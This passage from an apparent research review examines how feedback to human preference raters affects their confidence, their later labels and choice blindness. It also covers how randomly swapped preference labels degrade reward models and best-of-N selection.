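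Delayed feedback raised students' certainty even though the experimenter showed them the lineup photographs again just before giving it. Those who heard "Good" reported 71% certainty, compared with 44% in the control group. The students did not see the video again, so they couldn't check their choice against the original event.

#### Many small judgements

The witnesses made one memorable choice, whereas a rater may make hundreds. This could weaken the effect, because a mixture of approvals and corrections makes any single message less striking. It could also strengthen the effect, because the rater will remember less about each pair. Raters often receive feedback on a whole batch, such as an agreement rate of 92%. A rater who sees that figure could reasonably feel more confident in general, but it doesn't show which 8% of labels differed. Raising confidence equally on every label would make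 those 8% look more reliable than they should.

The low stakes of preference labelling are a weaker objection, because the laboratory experiments also had much less serious consequences than a criminal trial. The students in the 48-hour study received a little course credit and knew they were watching a video. A rater whose pay or future work depends on a reviewer's opinion may have more at stake than those students, and so may have a reason to report high confidence regardless of how confident they feel.

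The published effect sizes probably overstate the risk for a different reason. In the two experiments described in detail above, the lineup never contained the culprit, so every witness was wrong and many were guessing. In most preference tasks, one response is better, and raters can see relevant evidence and are often right. Feedback affects accurate people less, so its average effect on raters should be smaller, though it might affect their confidence in wrong labels just as much.

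The risk also depends on when the project asks about confidence. If raters record their confidence on the same screen as the label, before any message appears, feedback on that pair can't affect the recorded rating. Feedback can affect it if the project collects confidence ratings at the end of a batch, lets raters revise them after review, or returns to old labels to ask how certain people were.

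### The nearest tests with crowd workers

In the closest experiment, reported in *The Explanation Makes Sense* (Wang, Khatiwada and colleagues, 2026), 124 crowd workers classified short news extracts as left-leaning, centrist or right-leaning. Each worker judged three extracts and rated their confidence from 1 to 7. For each extract, they then saw GPT-4's label and explanation and could change both their classification and their confidence rating.

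Average confidence rose from 5.48 to 5.85 among workers who saw a one-sentence explanation, and from 5.11 to 5.60 among those who saw a longer one. It rose significantly whether or not the AI's label matched the reference label, which was based on the publisher's known political leaning. The share of workers' answers that matched the reference labels barely changed, from 47% to about 50%. These labels are an imperfect measure of accuracy because they are a convention and some extracts are ambiguous, although two trained researchers working separately matched them 90% and 82% of the time.

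This is similar to post-judgement feedback, because the AI's label agreed with the worker's first answer in about three-fifths of cases. But the workers also saw arguments, which may have given them good reasons to feel surer. They reported their current confidence, not what they remembered of their earlier confidence, so the study can't show whether that memory was distorted. The study also had no comparison group that rated the same extracts twice without seeing the AI's answer.

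Two other studies suggest that agreement with an AI is linked to confidence. *When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right* (2024) found that pathology experts' confidence averaged 3.87 out of 5 when an AI's advice was in line with their own first estimate and 3.24 when it was not. Easy cases could explain part of that gap, since experts and software are both more likely to get them right. In *As Confidence Aligns* (2025), people made a decision, saw an AI's advice and then decided again. The average gap between their confidence and the AI's shrank from 7.9 points to 3.0. An AI that expressed doubt might therefore lower a rater's confidence even if it agreed with the rater's label.

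Truthful feedback can instead improve calibration. In *Are You Really Sure?* (2024), people who learned whether their answers were correct had better-calibrated confidence than a control group. Such feedback helps people judge their own abilities on later items, but it only works where someone knows the right answer. The control group had the worst-calibrated confidence but considered it more appropriate than the feedback group considered theirs, so raters' own sense of whether their confidence is justified is a poor guide here too.

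Any test with raters would need a control group, because confidence can rise without feedback. Lebensfeld and Smalarz cite experiments by Shaw and McClure (1996) in which students answered some questions about a staged classroom interruption several times and became more confident in those answers, but no more accurate. In *How Annotation Trains Annotators* (2026), people labelling texts for signs of social influence gained self-confidence as they worked (d = 0.39). They relied mainly on practice and rereading the guidelines, and said that their ratings had moved from moderate to more extreme and confident. That study measured confidence in their general ability, not in particular labels, but a similar rise during a project could easily be mistaken for an effect of feedback.

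## How feedback changes later judgements

Feedback on one preference label can also change later labels. Suppose a rater chooses a short, correct answer over a longer one, and a reviewer returns the work, commenting that the longer answer was "more complete". The rater may then give length more weight over the next forty pairs. This shift affects the labels that train the model, whereas inflated confidence about a past judgement affects only the confidence ratings.

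The rater could learn something true about the task from the reviewer's comment, for instance that the short answer left out a warning the user needed. Or the rater could learn that this reviewer likes long answers. A rater who is told what most raters chose might start guessing the popular choice. Agreement between raters rises in all of these cases, so researchers can't use it to tell which one has happened.

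The table below illustrates this with invented figures. Of every 100 pairs, 70 are ordinary and 30 are misleading because the worse response is more polished. The last column shows how often two raters working separately choose the same response.

| What feedback has taught raters | Right on ordinary pairs | Right on misleading pairs | Overall accuracy | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 80% | 40% | 68% | 63% |
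| How to do the task | 90% | 60% | 81% | 73% |
| That the reviewer likes polish | 80% | 10% | 59% | 72% |
| To choose what most raters choose | 90% | 20% | 69% | 78% |

These raters become much more accurate only when they learn the task. Learning the reviewer's taste raises agreement almost as much but lowers accuracy. Raters who move towards the majority agree the most, but their accuracy hardly changes because they judge 7 more ordinary pairs correctly and 6 fewer misleading ones. Accuracy would rise too if the reviewer had excellent judgement or the majority were rarely fooled.

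### Feedback that laboratories have given

*Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) describes how OpenAI trained and monitored raters in its early work. New raters were first paid to train on a shared set of summaries. For some comparisons, they learned immediately which summary the researchers had chosen, and why. The researchers kept the raters who worked fast enough and agreed with them often enough. Later, 10–20% of each rater's questions came from a shared pool, and the researchers could show raters the cases on which they disagreed. Raters also discussed hard comparisons in a chat room and sometimes went over disagreements with researchers on video calls.

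This feedback conveyed part of the standard. The written instructions listed qualities such as accuracy and brevity in rough order of importance, but gave no firm rules for trading one off against another. Raters were instructed to learn how to make these trade-offs through practice and feedback.

The researchers measured a rater's accuracy by comparing the rater's choices with their own, so they couldn't tell whether a rater had learned the task or learned what the researchers liked. On one set of comparisons, raters matched the researchers 77% of the time, while the researchers matched each other 73% of the time. Agreement among the researchers ranged from about 65% to 80% depending on difficulty, but reached about 95% on comparisons they had discussed. Discussion may have revealed errors that one of them had missed, or they may simply have settled on a shared answer.

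OpenAI also checked whether raters' standards changed during the project. Most batches included comparisons between the same two kinds of summary, and the share of raters preferring each kind stayed roughly constant. This check could detect a change in standards, but not a mistaken standard that raters had learned in training.

For *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (2021), a second rater often reviewed the first rater's work and gave them detailed feedback, and the first rater had a chance to respond. Letting raters respond could limit the spread of a reviewer's personal taste, since they can point out things the reviewer missed.

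*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), OpenAI's InstructGPT paper, describes a similar system for about 40 contractors, with onboarding, detailed instructions and a chat room for questions. These raters agreed with each other 72.6% of the time. A separate group from the same vendors, who produced no training data, agreed 77.3% of the time. If working closely with OpenAI had made raters conform strongly, we would expect the first group to agree more. However, OpenAI did not design the comparison to test this, and had given only the first group a screening test.

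The paper also tested whether reward models had learned the habits of particular raters. Models trained on labels from four-fifths of the raters predicted those raters' choices 72.4% of the time and the remaining raters' choices 69.6% of the time. The small gap suggests that the models did not rely much on individual quirks, but it is weaker evidence about whether they learned a standard that all the raters had absorbed from the same onboarding.

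Laboratories appear to have published no equally detailed account of their feedback since 2022. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk describe preference labelling in 2026 as managed production, in which training, qualification tests, feedback and pay can all affect the labels. NVIDIA has suggested that one vendor's feedback may have led its raters to give bolder verdicts, a rare recent hint of how such feedback can affect labels.

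### Practice with a taught rule

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues trained two groups of ten people to choose between paths in their delivery-van grid, each by a different rule. One group learned to prefer the path with the higher score so far. The other learned to prefer the path that could still lead to the higher final score, which amounts to choosing the path with less regret. A control group of ten learned how the grid worked but received no rule for choosing.

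In training, participants first calculated the relevant scores for several paths and received feedback on their answers. They then judged six pairs of paths without guidance. Next, the researchers explained the rule, worked through an example and gave participants six more pairs, telling them after each one whether their choice was correct and why. The researchers then warned participants against using the rival rule. For example, they told the score-so-far group not to choose a path just because the van looked likely to do better later. Participants then judged six more pairs with feedback, followed by 50 pairs on a new map without feedback.

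In a follow-up, new groups went through the same training with the van but then judged the paths of a spaceship travelling to Earth. The spaceship world had different point values, which participants learned before judging. The table shows how often people's choices matched each rule.

| Rule | Paths judged | Control group | Trained group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Higher score so far | Delivery van | 53.7% | 75.5% |
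| Less regret | Delivery van | 68.8% | 75.4% |
| Higher score so far | Spaceship | 60.0% | 86.3% |
| Less regret | Spaceship | 72.9% | 72.6% |

Training in the score-so-far rule carried over to the spaceship, but training in the regret rule made no difference there. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suspect that calculating regret and then learning a second world tired people out. Participants trained in the regret rule found it harder to focus than those trained in the simpler rule, and they rated their own ability to calculate the relevant score lower. But their average difficulty rating was only 2.4 out of 7, near the easy end. The control group already matched the regret rule on 73% of pairs, which also left less room for improvement.

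People also followed a rule they only partly accepted. Participants in the van experiment rated how often they agreed that the path with the higher score so far was better, on a scale from 1 (never) to 7 (always). Their average answer was 4.2, compared with 6.3 for the regret rule. A reviewer could therefore teach raters to apply a standard they doubt, and nobody could detect those doubts from the labels alone.

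Labels that follow the taught rule don't always produce a better model. An algorithm reached near-optimal driving more often when it learned from the regret-trained group's labels than from the control group's. Labels from the group trained on the score so far did comparatively badly in the van experiment, although they fitted the algorithm's assumption much better than the control labels did. The researchers attribute this to the difficulty of working out the true point values from such labels. In the spaceship experiment, training labellers in either rule helped the algorithm.

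The experiment can't show how much of the change came from feedback, because trained participants also received an explanation and a worked example. Their final question also named the rule they were taught, for example "which path has the highest score so far?", while the control group was asked "Which path do you prefer?". In the van experiment, the researchers removed 19 of 49 participants for poor understanding or inattention, including 9 of 19 in the control group and 1 of 11 in the regret group, so those two groups may no longer have been comparable.

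Each group also had only ten people. If labels from the same person correlate at 0.05, as assumed earlier for the wording experiment, the 22-point shift towards the score-so-far rule is still about four standard errors. The 7-point shift towards the regret rule falls to just over one, so it could easily be due to chance.

### The mix of answers among gold questions

Gold questions can teach raters which answers to expect as well as how to do the task. Le, Edmonds and colleagues tested this in *Ensuring quality in crowdsourced search relevance evaluation* (2010) with crowd workers who labelled product search results "matching", "not matching", "off topic" or "spam". For the search "iPhone", a phone is matching and a phone case is not.

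Workers had to pass a training round of 20 results, then answered five gold questions for every 20 results they judged. When they got one wrong, they saw the right answer and the reason for it. Those who made too many mistakes received a warning and then lost access to the task.

The researchers ran five versions of the task at the same time, each with a different mix of correct answers among the gold questions. Apart from the gold questions, 83% of the results in every version were "not matching".

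| Gold questions with the answer "not matching" | Average accuracy of individual workers | Share of "not matching" results that workers labelled correctly |
|---|---|---|
| 8% | 69.0% | 70.4% |
| 23% | 70.8% | 71.4% |
| 47% | 74.9% | 77.4% |
| 56% | 76.3% | 80.0% |
| 84% | 79.0% | 82.8% |

Workers chose "not matching" more often on other questions when it was the right answer to more of the gold questions. The published averages imply that they chose it for about 64% of results in the first version and 75% in the last. Their accuracy improved because "not matching" was usually correct. But someone who chose it every time without reading anything would have been right 83% of the time, more often than the average worker in any version.

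When the researchers took a majority vote of five workers' answers on each search result, however, accuracy was highest (87.7%) in the version with 47% "not matching" gold questions. It was 85.0% in the version with 84%, the mix closest to the real work. This makes sense if the 84% mix gave workers a shared expectation, because a majority vote can't correct shared mistakes.

The 2.7-point difference between those two votes could be due to chance. The published percentages imply a test set of about 600 results, so the difference is only 16 results. The rise in individual accuracy across all five versions is better evidence that the mix matters. Because every version included feedback, the study can't show whether workers would have done better or worse without it.

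For preference labels, the most obvious precaution is to place the correct response first in half of the gold questions. Other features are harder to balance because gold pairs need a clear right answer, and the better response in such pairs may often be longer or more carefully formatted. Raters who repeatedly see the longer response marked correct could start to use length as a shortcut on pairs where it is a poor guide. This is plausible given the results of Le and colleagues, but they tested the frequency of answer categories, not the features of correct responses.

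### Absorbing an AI's bias

A project can also give feedback by showing raters an AI's answer after they have given their own. Glickman and Sharot (2024), in *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, tested whether people pick up an AI's bias this way. Participants saw 12 faces for half a second and decided whether the average expression was more sad or more happy. Exactly half of the sets were sadder. An initial group of 50 people answered "more sad" 53% of the time, and a neural network trained on their answers did so 65% of the time.

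Another 50 people then judged 300 sets of faces. For each set, they answered, saw the network's answer and could then change their own. Glickman and Sharot focused on the first answers, which people gave before seeing the network's answer for that set. Before working with the network, participants had answered "more sad" 49.9% of the time. With the network, the share was 50.7% in the first block of trials and 61.4% in the last, so the network's earlier answers had changed how people judged new faces.

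The same procedure with another person's answers produced no significant drift. Those answers were less biased, at about 55% "more sad", so participants had less bias to pick up. Participants' beliefs about the source also mattered. When the researchers presented the human answers as an AI's, participants' share of "more sad" answers rose from 49.0% to 54.6%. When they presented the network's answers as a person's, it rose from 50.5% to 55.3%.

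These results suggest that a rater might learn more from an AI judge's verdicts than from a colleague's choices. They are also evidence against the assumption that people always conform to others. But participants saw only one person's answer at a time, and a message that 85% of raters disagreed might influence a rater more. Participants also had little evidence of their own because they saw the 12 faces for only half a second, whereas raters can read two responses at their own pace.

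### Feedback that makes people more accurate

Glickman and Sharot also found that feedback can improve people's independent judgement. In a second experiment, 120 people watched moving dots for one second and estimated what percentage were moving to the right. They worked with three algorithms in turn, for 30 trials each. One always gave the correct percentage, another overstated it by about 25 points on average, and the third made errors of the same average size but in both directions. People saw an algorithm's answer only after giving their own estimate, so they could not copy it.

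When people made estimates on their own, they were wrong by 15.0 points on average. With the accurate algorithm, their average error fell to 13.5 points. Practice alone doesn't explain the improvement, because the order of the algorithms varied and people did significantly better with the accurate one than with either of the others.

The biased algorithm moved estimates about 2 points to the right, while the erratic one had no significant effect on bias or accuracy. If the same is true of preference labelling, a reviewer who makes careless mistakes in both directions may distort later labels less than a consistent reviewer with a mistaken standard.

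Both kinds of learning continued over longer sessions. In follow-up tests with 50 people each, the accurate algorithm reduced the average error by 3.6 points over five blocks of trials, and the biased one moved estimates by 5.0 points. In the original experiment, people believed the accurate algorithm had influenced them more than the biased one, but the two effects were equally strong. Raters may therefore be unable to tell whether feedback has made them more accurate or more biased.

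In *Are You Really Sure?*, feedback on correctness also improved calibration. Both this study and the dots experiment based their feedback on a known answer for each item, and neither used preference labels.

Le and colleagues argue for this kind of feedback because some honest workers misunderstand what the task's designer wants, and many probably skip the instructions until they learn they have made a mistake. A gold question with an explanation can correct a misunderstanding before it affects hundreds of labels.

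Preference tasks can include similar feedback when the answer can be checked, for example when one response contains a program that fails or cites a paper that doesn't exist. Giving the reason should help, because a rater told only that "B was better" has to guess why and may pick the wrong feature. With the goldfish poems, raters could learn from feedback only what someone else liked. A developer may still want raters to learn that taste, but higher agreement would then show only that they had learned it, not that it was correct.

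### Knowing that a choice trains an AI

Raters may also judge differently when they know what their labels are for. Treiman, Ho and Kool (2023) studied this in *Humans Forgo Reward to Instill Fairness into AI*, using the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split $10 and the other accepts or rejects the offer. If the offer is rejected, neither player gets anything. The researchers analysed the responses of 213 people to 24 offers between $1 and $6. They told about half the participants that their responses would train an AI they would face in a later session.

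People who thought they were training an AI rejected more offers of $3 or less than the control group did, but the two groups treated higher offers the same way. In a second experiment, participants did this even when only other people would face the AI. Participants received only 5% of their winnings from one randomly chosen round, so rejecting a $3 offer could cost them at most 15 cents.

The change also persisted after people stopped training the AI. In *The consequences of AI training on human decision-making* (2024), Treiman, Ho and Kool invited people back and told them their responses would no longer train an AI. Those who had previously trained one still responded in the altered way, which the researchers interpret as a habit.

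People's motives are less clear. In *Do People Think Fast or Slow When Training AI?* (2025), the same researchers designed the game so that accepting unfair offers would maximise both current and future rewards. People still rejected these offers, which suggests that they relied more on intuition than calculation. According to *Humans change their own behavior when training AI*, an account from Washington University in St. Louis, the researchers had not asked participants why. Kool suggested that the experiment may simply have brought out a natural tendency to reject unfair offers.

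Preference labelling differs from the game because raters have no money to give up, and those who label for an AI company usually know they are training a model. If the effect carries over, a rater might choose the reply they think an AI ought to give over the one they would like to receive. For example, someone who enjoys blunt jokes might still choose the more careful reply. That choice is an error only if the question asked which reply they would like to receive.

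Raters could also carry a lasting habit from one project to another. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk point out that people may move between safety work and preference ranking for the same vendor, and they worry that the strain of one task could affect judgements in the other. Similarly, a rater who was rewarded for a month for choosing cautious replies might still favour caution when judging short stories, although no study described here has tested this.

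## Whether raters notice that their choice has been swapped

Feedback can misstate how good a rater's choice was or which choice the rater made. People often accept a false record of their choice and explain it as if it were their own decision. Psychologists discovered this effect, called choice blindness, in experiments where people chose between faces, and one study has since looked for it in comparisons of chatbot responses.

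### The original experiment with faces

Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005), in *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, showed 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of women and asked which face in each pair they found more attractive. After some choices, the experimenter handed them the photograph they had chosen and asked why they had chosen it. For three pairs, the experimenter used a card trick to hand them the rejected photograph instead.

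Participants objected at once to 46 of 354 swaps, or 13%. In later interviews, the researchers asked increasingly specific questions and let anyone with suspicions pick out the photographs that might have been switched. Counting these later reports, participants noticed no more than 26% of the swaps. They noticed somewhat more swaps when they had unlimited time to choose, but no more when the two faces looked very different.

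Participants' explanations for swapped faces were as detailed, emotional and certain as those for real choices. Some mentioned features that only the swapped face had, such as dark hair when the participant had chosen a blonde woman. Others fit only the original choice, such as praise for a smile when the woman in the swapped photograph looked solemn.

### Four secret swaps per rater

Wenbin Wu adapted this method to preference labelling in *Aligning to Illusions*. The paper also covers AI judges and reward models trained on deliberately flipped labels, but only its first experiment involved human raters. In that experiment, 50 crowd workers each compared 20 pairs of responses from Anthropic's public preference data. For each pair, they read the conversation with the two responses side by side and chose the better one.

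After half of the comparisons, a new page showed a single response under the heading "You selected this response as the better one" and asked for a written justification. On four of these ten pages, the response shown was the one the rater had rejected. None of the ten pages had an "A" or "B" label, and raters could no longer see the other response.

Raters reported 18 of the 200 swaps (9%). Two AI coders independently read each justification and counted a swap as detected only if the rater explicitly wrote that the displayed response was not the one they had selected. The coders agreed on every case. Criticism of the response did not count, so the coders would have marked a swap as missed if the rater only called the response unhelpful, perhaps for the same reason they had rejected it.

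All 18 reports came from 11 raters, who saw 44 swaps in total. Another nine raters reported nothing while working but described the swapping in a questionnaire afterwards. Altogether, 20 raters (40%) showed some awareness.

The published margin of error for the share of swaps that went unreported, 86% to 94%, treats all 200 swaps as independent, although each rater contributed four. Of the 50 raters, 22% reported at least one swap. Because the sample was so small, the share in a larger group could plausibly be anywhere from 13% to 35%.

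### What the justifications described

AI coders also sorted the justifications by which response they described, and a manual check followed.

| Justification | Number | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reports the swap | 18 | 9% | "This is not the answer I selected" |
| Matches the original choice | 69 | 34.5% | Praise for details about Columbus that only the original choice contained |
| Matches the displayed response | 42 | 21% | Praise for a list of steps that only the displayed response contained |
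| Too vague to tell | 71 | 35.5% | "Good response. I like it" |

In one comparison, a user had asked why people call Lucifer the "morning star". The rater chose a response that linked the name to Venus, which shines like a bright star in the morning sky, and suggested that people came to associate the planet with the Devil. The justification page instead displayed the other response, which described Lucifer as simply a planet and the brightest object in the night sky apart from the moon and the sun. The rater praised the displayed response for its "specific and accurate information" and cited the comparison with the moon and the sun.

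Only the rejected response contained that comparison, so the rater must have taken it from the page. The comparison is also a poor reason to prefer the response, because the sun isn't in the night sky and the text doesn't mention the Devil.

Clear cases like this make up about a fifth of the total. More often, raters described the response they had really chosen, so they still knew which one they had liked. Some may have written from memory without reading the page closely, while others may have noticed the wrong response and defended their real choice anyway.

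These categories are hard to tell apart. When three more AI coders rechecked the justifications that seemed to match the displayed response, they reclassified 13 of them. Two responses to the same prompt also tend to overlap, and Wu did not report the same sorting for comparisons without a swap, so we don't know how often an honest justification would seem to match the wrong response by accident.

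### Noticing without objecting

Raters may notice a swap and not report it. Wu's page asked them for their reasons but didn't ask whether it showed the response they had chosen. Raters also needed an approval rate of at least 95% on earlier work to take part, and some may not have wanted to risk that rate by complaining.

An older experiment with typed explanations suggests that many people notice a swap without saying so at the time. In *Manipulation Detection and Preference Alterations in a Choice Blindness Paradigm*, Taya, Gupta and colleagues (2014) had 32 people choose between faces on a computer and swapped five of each person's choices. Participants reported 17% of the swaps at the time. By the end, 75% of participants had mentioned the swapping, either at the time or when a questionnaire asked whether they had noticed any problems. Taya and colleagues caution that some of the late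 reports may have been guesses.

Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues (2025) looked for hidden detection more directly in *Restoring sight in choice blindness*. In each of two experiments, they swapped 8 of every participant's 30 choices and measured pupil size, which increases with surprise. Participants looked at the picture they had supposedly chosen for five seconds, then explained the choice aloud. Afterwards, the researchers revealed the trick and asked participants to pick out the swapped pairs.

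| Result | Colour photographs (41 people) | Grey portraits (23 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Swaps reported at the time | 56% | 60% |
| Unreported swaps identified afterwards | 83% | 29% |
| Unswapped pairs wrongly identified as swapped | 3% | 9% |

The researchers estimate that participants noticed 65.5% of unreported swaps. In the experiment with colour photographs, up to 80% of participants noticed at least one swap without reporting it. Those who reported some swaps but not others often said they had first suspected a wrong key press or a computer error. Of the ten who reported none, nine said they thought the swaps were part of the experiment, and eight admitted inventing reasons for the picture on the screen.

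The 65.5% estimate depends heavily on the colour photographs, which supplied two-thirds of the unreported swaps and were much easier to remember than the faces. It also relies on what people remembered after learning about the trick, when some may have worked out which pictures they would never have chosen. Raters might remember chatbot responses as well as the photographs, or only as well as the faces.

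Pupils widened on swapped trials whether or not participants reported the swap. With the grey portraits, pupils widened even for swaps that participants neither reported nor identified later. Participants may have noticed these swaps and then forgotten them, or pupils may react to a mismatch that the person never consciously notices.

In *Choice Blindness and Preference Change* (2013), Johansson, Hall and colleagues argued against hidden detection, partly because their group's early data showed no pupil widening on undetected swaps. According to Grassi and colleagues, members of that group did find widening in a 2023 paper, but attributed it to mental effort.

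The interviews from 2005 are better evidence that some people really don't notice the swap. Of the participants who had noticed nothing, 84% believed they would have spotted such a swap, and many were surprised to learn what had happened. Someone who had noticed but kept quiet would be unlikely to answer that way. Johansson also told the British Psychological Society that the interviews had ruled out fear of speaking up as the explanation.

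Wu's 9% is therefore a minimum for how often raters noticed. If every justification that matched the original choice came from a rater who had noticed, the figure would be about 44%, and some raters who gave vague justifications may also have noticed. The difference between missing a swap and noticing it silently matters for judging how firm preferences are, because a rater who notices and says nothing still has the original preference. Wu argues that it hardly matters to a developer, who receives the same data either way.

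### Choices that were easy to lose track of

Raters in Wu's experiment had little to remember about the responses. Each response was 50 to 500 characters long, at most about 90 words, and many were poor. Two responses could form a pair if they differed in just over a tenth of their characters, so some pairs may have been nearly identical.

Wu's raters matched the choice recorded in Anthropic's dataset only 56% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin toss and 63% for Anthropic's researchers. Probably many pairs of responses were similar in quality or the raters were not reading carefully, so they may often have had only a slight preference.

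Grassi and colleagues found that people were more likely to report a swap when they had been surer of their choice. Wu did not ask raters how sure they were, so the experiment can't show whether they would also miss swaps when they were confident.

Weak preferences are unlikely to be the whole explanation, because people also accept altered answers to political questions. Hall, Strandberg and colleagues (2013), in *How the Polls Can Be Both Spot On and Dead Wrong*, secretly changed Swedish voters' answers on divisive election issues, and participants detected no more than 22% of the changes. Strandberg, Olson and colleagues (2020), in *Depolarizing American voters*, altered people's ratings of Hillary Clinton and Donald Trump to be more moderate. When asked to explain the altered ratings, 94% accepted them as their own. A shift towards the middle is easier to accept than a reversal, but many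 people would expect to recognise their own opinions of these candidates.

### The value of a written justification

Developers sometimes ask raters to explain their choices, as NVIDIA did for its preference labels. The explanations can help show what raters valued, but Wu's results make them weak evidence of a firm preference. When raters didn't report a swap, they spent about as much time justifying the swapped choice as they did justifying real choices, and wrote about as much. People can write a fluent explanation of what is good about a response even if they rejected it a moment earlier.

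Justifications are even less trustworthy because some people notice the swap and hide it. The participants who knowingly invented reasons for choosing a picture they had rejected still knew which one they preferred, but their explanations would have misled a reader about their preference.

Specific justifications are still somewhat useful for checking which response the rater meant. Suppose faulty software records the wrong response on 5% of comparisons and then asks raters to justify it. If raters flag 9% of these errors, as they did in Wu's experiment, the error rate falls only to about 4.6%. A reviewer who also compared each justification with both responses might catch as many as 44% of the errors, reducing the rate to as low as 2.8%. Vague justifications would not help, and the reviewer would wrongly flag some correctly recorded choices.

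A confidence rating may contain information that the written reasons lack. In *A massive experiment on choice blindness in political decisions*, Rieznik, Moscovich and colleagues (2017) altered people's answers to political questions in Argentina. Participants reported lower confidence in the altered answers than in unaltered ones, even when they had not detected the change. Nobody appears to have tested this with preference labels.

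### Why a missed swap does not make the label wrong

An ordinary labelling system records the choice when the rater selects a response. Wu introduced the swap after that point, so the original choice could still have served as a correct record of what the rater preferred. The 91% figure measures how often raters failed to report a swapped choice, not the share of preference labels that are wrong.

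Wu writes that raters who notice a swap but don't object produce the same "corrupted training signal" as those who miss it. That would be true only if the system saved the swapped-in response as the final choice, which could happen through a software error or if a reviewer changed a label and asked the rater to confirm it.

Wu cites a real recording error, a scoring bug in the UltraFeedback dataset. Correcting the scores changed the preferred response in nearly half of the examples. An AI model had supplied those scores, so the case doesn't show whether human raters would have caught the mistake. But Wu's experiment suggests that developers shouldn't count on raters to report such errors unprompted.

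### Effects on later preferences

Misleading people about what they chose can also change their later choices. Johansson and colleagues (2013) repeated the card trick and then asked participants to choose between the same faces again. A follow-up left out the attractiveness ratings that participants had given between the two choices. In a control condition, participants spent extra time looking at one face or the other without being misled about their choice.

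| Condition | Same choice again after seeing the chosen face | Same choice again after seeing the rejected face |
|---|---|---|
| Card trick, with ratings | 93% | 57% |
| Card trick, without ratings | 83% | 62% |
| Extra viewing only, no trick | 88% | 78% |

In the version with ratings, participants repeated their original choice on 44% of the pairs where they had missed the swap and 83% of the pairs where they had detected it. The 10-point difference in the control condition was not significant, so familiarity may contribute to the effect but probably doesn't explain all of it.

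Taya and colleagues criticised the ratings because participants always rated the supposedly chosen face first. Anyone who tended to score the first face higher would have seemed to change their preference, and those scores could have influenced the next choice. The follow-up without ratings avoids this problem, so its smaller gap of about 22 points is the better estimate.

In their own experiment, Taya and colleagues had participants rate every face in random order about six minutes after the choices. Swaps narrowed the gap in attractiveness ratings between the chosen and rejected faces, but did not significantly increase how often people came to prefer the rejected one. Among the 25 people who rated the faces again about two weeks later, the effect had disappeared.

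Explaining a real choice had the opposite effect and strengthened the original preference. A few minutes later, the chosen face was ahead by 0.91 standard deviations when participants had explained the choice and by 0.68 when they had not. Asking raters to justify an ordinary label might therefore temporarily strengthen their preference, so a repeat test on the same day could make their choices look more stable than they are.

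The political studies disagree about longer-term consequences. Johansson and colleagues report that the altered survey answers in Sweden strongly influenced how people intended to vote, but Rieznik and colleagues found no change in voting intentions in Argentina. Wu did not ask raters to judge the swapped pairs again, so we do not yet know whether a false record would change later preference labels.

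## What distorted labels do to the trained model

Random errors in preference labels mostly make a reward model learn less, while errors that many raters share lead it to learn something false. Most evidence of how these errors affect trained models comes from studies of preference labels for AI text, where researchers usually added the errors themselves or modelled them mathematically. The delivery-van experiments are a rare case in which researchers traced a real effect of wording from raters' choices to what an algorithm learned.

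### Swapping labels at random

In a separate experiment for *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu trained reward models of two sizes, 86 million and 2 billion parameters, on HH-RLHF, Anthropic's public collection of preference labels. Before training, he swapped the chosen and rejected responses in a random 0%, 10%, 20%, 30% or 50% of the 160,800 training pairs. At 50%, the labels contain no information about which response was better. He then tested the models on 8,552 pairs with unaltered labels.

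Wu measured how often the model gave the chosen response the higher score (held-out accuracy) and by how much on average (the margin). The margin shrank quickly. Wu estimated that swapping 16.3% of labels halved it for the small model, and swapping 32.6% halved it for the larger one. Accuracy barely changed at first. The small model's accuracy fell by 0.9 percentage points with 10% of labels swapped, 2.5 with 20% and 4.5 with 30%. With 50% swapped, it fell by 17.4 points and the model was guessing.

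Some loss of margin is unavoidable when labels are swapped. If raters would choose response A 90% of the time and a tenth of the labels are swapped, A wins only 82% of them (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1), and the margin in the Bradley-Terry formula falls from 2.2 to 1.5. A model that fitted the labels perfectly would lose half its margin on such pairs if about 19% of labels were swapped, and on near ties if 25% were.

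A smaller margin can also be harmless. If every gap shrank by the same proportion, the responses would stay in the same order, and the developer could compensate by weakening the penalty that keeps the language model close to its starting point. But Wu's other results suggest that the order changed. With 10% of labels swapped, the small model disagreed with the clean model about which response was better on 11% of test pairs. Since accuracy fell by only 0.9 points, about 6% of pairs must have gone from right to wrong and 5% from wrong to right. Two models trained on clean labels from different random starts would also disagree on some pairs, so the swaps probably caused only part of the disagreement.

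The corrupted models also relied more on length. The correlation between a response's length and its score rose from 0.16 with clean labels to 0.29 with 30% of the labels swapped.

To see how this would affect a model's output, Wu had another language model write 64 responses to each of 200 prompts. Each reward model picked the response it scored highest from the first response alone, then from the first 2, 4 and so on up to 64. This method, best-of-N, depends only on the order of the scores, so shrinking every margin equally would not change the picks. Wu graded the picks with the reward model trained on clean labels. Choosing from 64 responses instead of one raised the grade by 0.335 when that same model made the picks, and by almost nothing when the model trained with 50% of labels swapped made them.

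The scores that the corrupted models gave their chosen responses still rose as they had more responses to choose from. This happens with any scorer, even a random one, because the highest of 64 scores is usually higher than the highest of four. A developer who watched only those scores would see steady improvement. The size of the loss is less certain, because the clean model was one of the models being compared and also judged the results, and because best-of-N is much simpler than full reinforcement learning.

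#### Errors on close comparisons

Wu also swapped 30% of labels selectively, choosing either the closest pairs (those with the smallest margins) or the easiest (those with the largest). Swapping the closest pairs nearly eliminated the margin in both models, while swapping the easiest left it largely intact. The small model disagreed with the clean one on 40% of test pairs when the closest pairs were swapped and 23% when the easiest were. If this holds generally, it is a problem for preference labelling, because a position effect of a given strength changes more choices when the responses are close in quality. The same is probably true of hints and wording.

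Wu's explanation for this finding is that close pairs supply most of what a reward model learns. That makes sense for correct labels, but a wrong label should change the model's scores more on an easy pair than on a near tie, because it contradicts them more strongly. The paper describes the two groups only as the pairs with the highest and lowest margins, so it is unclear exactly how Wu sorted them. Reversing every close label also distorts the data far more than a poorly worded question would. The result needs repeating before developers rely on it.

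### Why held-out accuracy misses the damage

Accuracy on held-out labels depends only on which response scores higher. If the score gap between a good answer and a bad one shrinks from 2 to 0.1, the pair still counts as correct.

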